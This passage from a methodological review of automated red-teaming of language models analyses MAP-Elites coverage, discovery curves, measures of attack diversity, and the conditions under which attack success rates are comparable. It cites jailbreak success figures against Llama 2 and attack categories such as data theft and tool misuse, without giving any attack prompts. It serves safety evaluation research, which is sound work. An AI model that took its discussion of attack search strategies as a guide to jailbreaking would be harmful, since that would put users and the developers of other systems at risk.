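Other mathematical results concern the archive that a MAP-Elites search builds. The simplest case has 216 cells, as in the small study of four models, and assumes that each new prompt is equally likely to land in any cell. The first prompt always fills an empty cell. When j cells are full, the chance of filling another is (216 − j)/216, so the average wait is 216/(216 − j) draws. Adding up the waits gives

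216 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/216) ≈ 1,290 draws

The last ten cells alone take about 630 of these draws, nearly half the total.

The figure of 1,290 applies only if all cells are equally likely. A cell that one prompt in 10,000 reaches takes 10,000 draws on average to fill, and a cell that no prompt can reach will never fill. Before using 1,290 as a target, the researchers would need to know how likely each cell is, which is usually one of the things they want to find out.

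In a real MAP-Elites search, the chance of reaching a cell also depends on which parents are already in the archive. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, prove how long reaching cells takes in a simple setting. Candidates are strings of n bits, and each possible number of ones has its own cell. At each step, the program picks a random elite and flips each bit with probability 1/n.

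Their proof considers one path through the grid. The program can move from a cell with i ones to the cell with i − 1 by choosing the right elite, with probability at least 1/(n + 1), and then flipping exactly one of its ones, with probability at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the waiting times in both directions shows that the average time to fill the archive grows no faster than n² log n. With 99 bits and 100 cells, this sum is at most about 280,000 evaluations.

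This limit holds for any fitness function, because an empty cell accepts a candidate regardless of its score. If the score depends only on the number of ones, as it does in a single trap function, filling every cell also finds the best solution.

Using fewer, wider cells can make the search much slower. Suppose the score is the number of ones and each cell covers five consecutive counts of ones, which reduces the grid from 100 cells to 20. Each cell keeps only its highest scorer, so the elite in the cell for five to nine ones will have nine. To reach the cell for zero to four, its child has to lose five ones in a single mutation. Filling the archive then takes more than a billion evaluations on average. A red-teaming archive with a few broad categories could have the same problem if the best attack in one category is a poor starting point for the next.

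A full archive may also miss the best candidate in a cell. The middle cell contains a huge number of strings, and if only one of them scores well, finding it can take time exponential in n. In red teaming, a cell could hold a mildly harmful response while a much worse one remains undiscovered.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) gives a guarantee for problems in which a program chooses a limited number of items and each addition helps less as the selection grows. On these problems, MAP-Elites finds a selection at least 63% as good as the best one, in an average time that grows no faster than n²(log n + k), where n is the number of items available and k is the number chosen. Choosing 50 known prompts that together expose as many known failure types as possible would be such a problem, but the guarantee does not extend to failures that nobody has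 found.

All these results depend on the cells matching the problem well. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of zero and one for some bits would invalidate their proof for functions like the trap. No one has a comparable proof for a grid of risk categories and attack styles, where the chance that a mutation reaches a neighboring cell is unknown.

Reaching every cell also means little without the list of cells. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "full category coverage" of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025, with 47 vulnerabilities found in six categories, including data theft and inappropriate tool use. It counts a category as covered once a single prompt scores above a threshold, so six of the 47, one in each category, could have been enough. Harmful medical advice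 was not one of the six categories, so the search could have reached full coverage without testing for it.

### Distinct attacks and discovery curves

Timm and colleagues calculate an effective number of attacks, which discounts attacks that share techniques so that near-copies are not counted as separate findings. The similarity between two attacks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one uses techniques A, B and C and the other uses B, C and D, they share two of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Techniques common to every attack do not count towards either number.

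When all the attacks have equal weight, the effective number is the square of the number of attacks divided by the sum of the similarities between all pairs, including each attack with itself. For ten successful attacks, it works out as follows:

| The ten attacks | Effective number |
|---|---|
| All unrelated | 10 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Eight copies of one attack and two unrelated attacks | 1.5 |
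| All identical | 1 |

The third row contains three different attacks, but seven extra copies lower its effective number from 3 to 1.5. The measure therefore describes how concentrated a collection is, and researchers should report the number of distinct kinds next to it. Timm and colleagues know which techniques went into each attack because they built the attacks from a list of techniques. Evolved prompts have no such list, so someone would have to identify their techniques afterwards.

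A discovery curve shows how success increases with the budget. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with up to ten attack strategies per harmful task and recorded which strategy first succeeded. Their curve shows the share of tasks on which an attack had succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on. They summarize the curve by adding up these shares.

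Suppose two agents both fail on 60% of tasks after ten strategies. The first agent's failure rate reaches 60% on the first strategy, so the total of its rates after each strategy is 10 × 0.6 = 6. The second agent's failure rate rises by six percentage points with each strategy, so its total is 0.06 + 0.12 + … + 0.60 = 3.3. The first agent's total is higher because an attacker would break it much sooner.

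To support a claim about coverage, the curve should show the number of distinct failure types instead of the share of tasks broken. Talokar and colleagues stop testing a task after its first success, so their curves can't show whether more strategies would have exposed other weaknesses. A flat stretch in any such curve can mean that few failures remain or that the search is stuck. In the trap, even a search that keeps 11110 can have a long flat stretch just before it finds the best solution.

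Fuzzing researchers use the slope of a similar curve to decide when to stop. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Such a rule is a reasonable way to save computing time, but a slow rate of discovery does not measure safety.

### When success rates are comparable

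Much of the evidence about red-teaming methods comes from comparing success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for these comparisons. First, the rates must measure quantities that it makes sense to compare. Their analogy for breaking this condition is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Second, each rate must measure its intended quantity accurately.

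To meet the first condition, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating before the test what counts as a failure, which distribution of harmful goals the prompts represent, and what resources the attacker has, including the number of attempts per goal. As an example, they cite an older comparison of 17 attack methods, in which the best method succeeded on 88% of requests to the 2023 model Llama 2 7B Chat, with about 50 attempts per request. They reached 83% by repeating plain requests. The judges were not identical, but the sophisticated method may have added very little. A new method should therefore have to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

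Test requests can fail the second condition. That comparison included ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable, so a high success rate on those requests is weak evidence about safety.

The judge's error rates may also differ between methods. Some attacks add meaningless text that can make the target produce confused responses, and judges may wrongly label these as successes. A fair test of inherited credit would give searches with and without it the same harmful goals, total number of queries and number of final attempts. People would then check a random sample of the judge's decisions from each search.

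### Four claims and the evidence they need

These conditions apply to measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can also be used just to show that a failure exists, which requires far less evidence. The table lists the evidence required for four increasingly strong claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can an evolutionary search provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| This failure exists. | The prompt, the model's version and settings, the response, and a person's confirmation that the response breaks a stated rule | Yes |
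| The search reached these cells. | A published list of cells, a check that each prompt belongs in its cell, the number of attempts per cell, and a statement of whether "reached" requires a failure | Yes, but only for the cells on the list |
| Failures are rarer than x under distribution D. | An unchanged model, about 3/x independent draws from D with no failures (for 95% confidence), more draws if the judge misses some failures, and an agreed definition of failure | No. It needs a separate random sample, drawn without feedback |
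| No failures remain. | A test of every possible input and response, or a proof that covers them all | No. Sampling can lower the limit on the failure rate but never bring it to zero |
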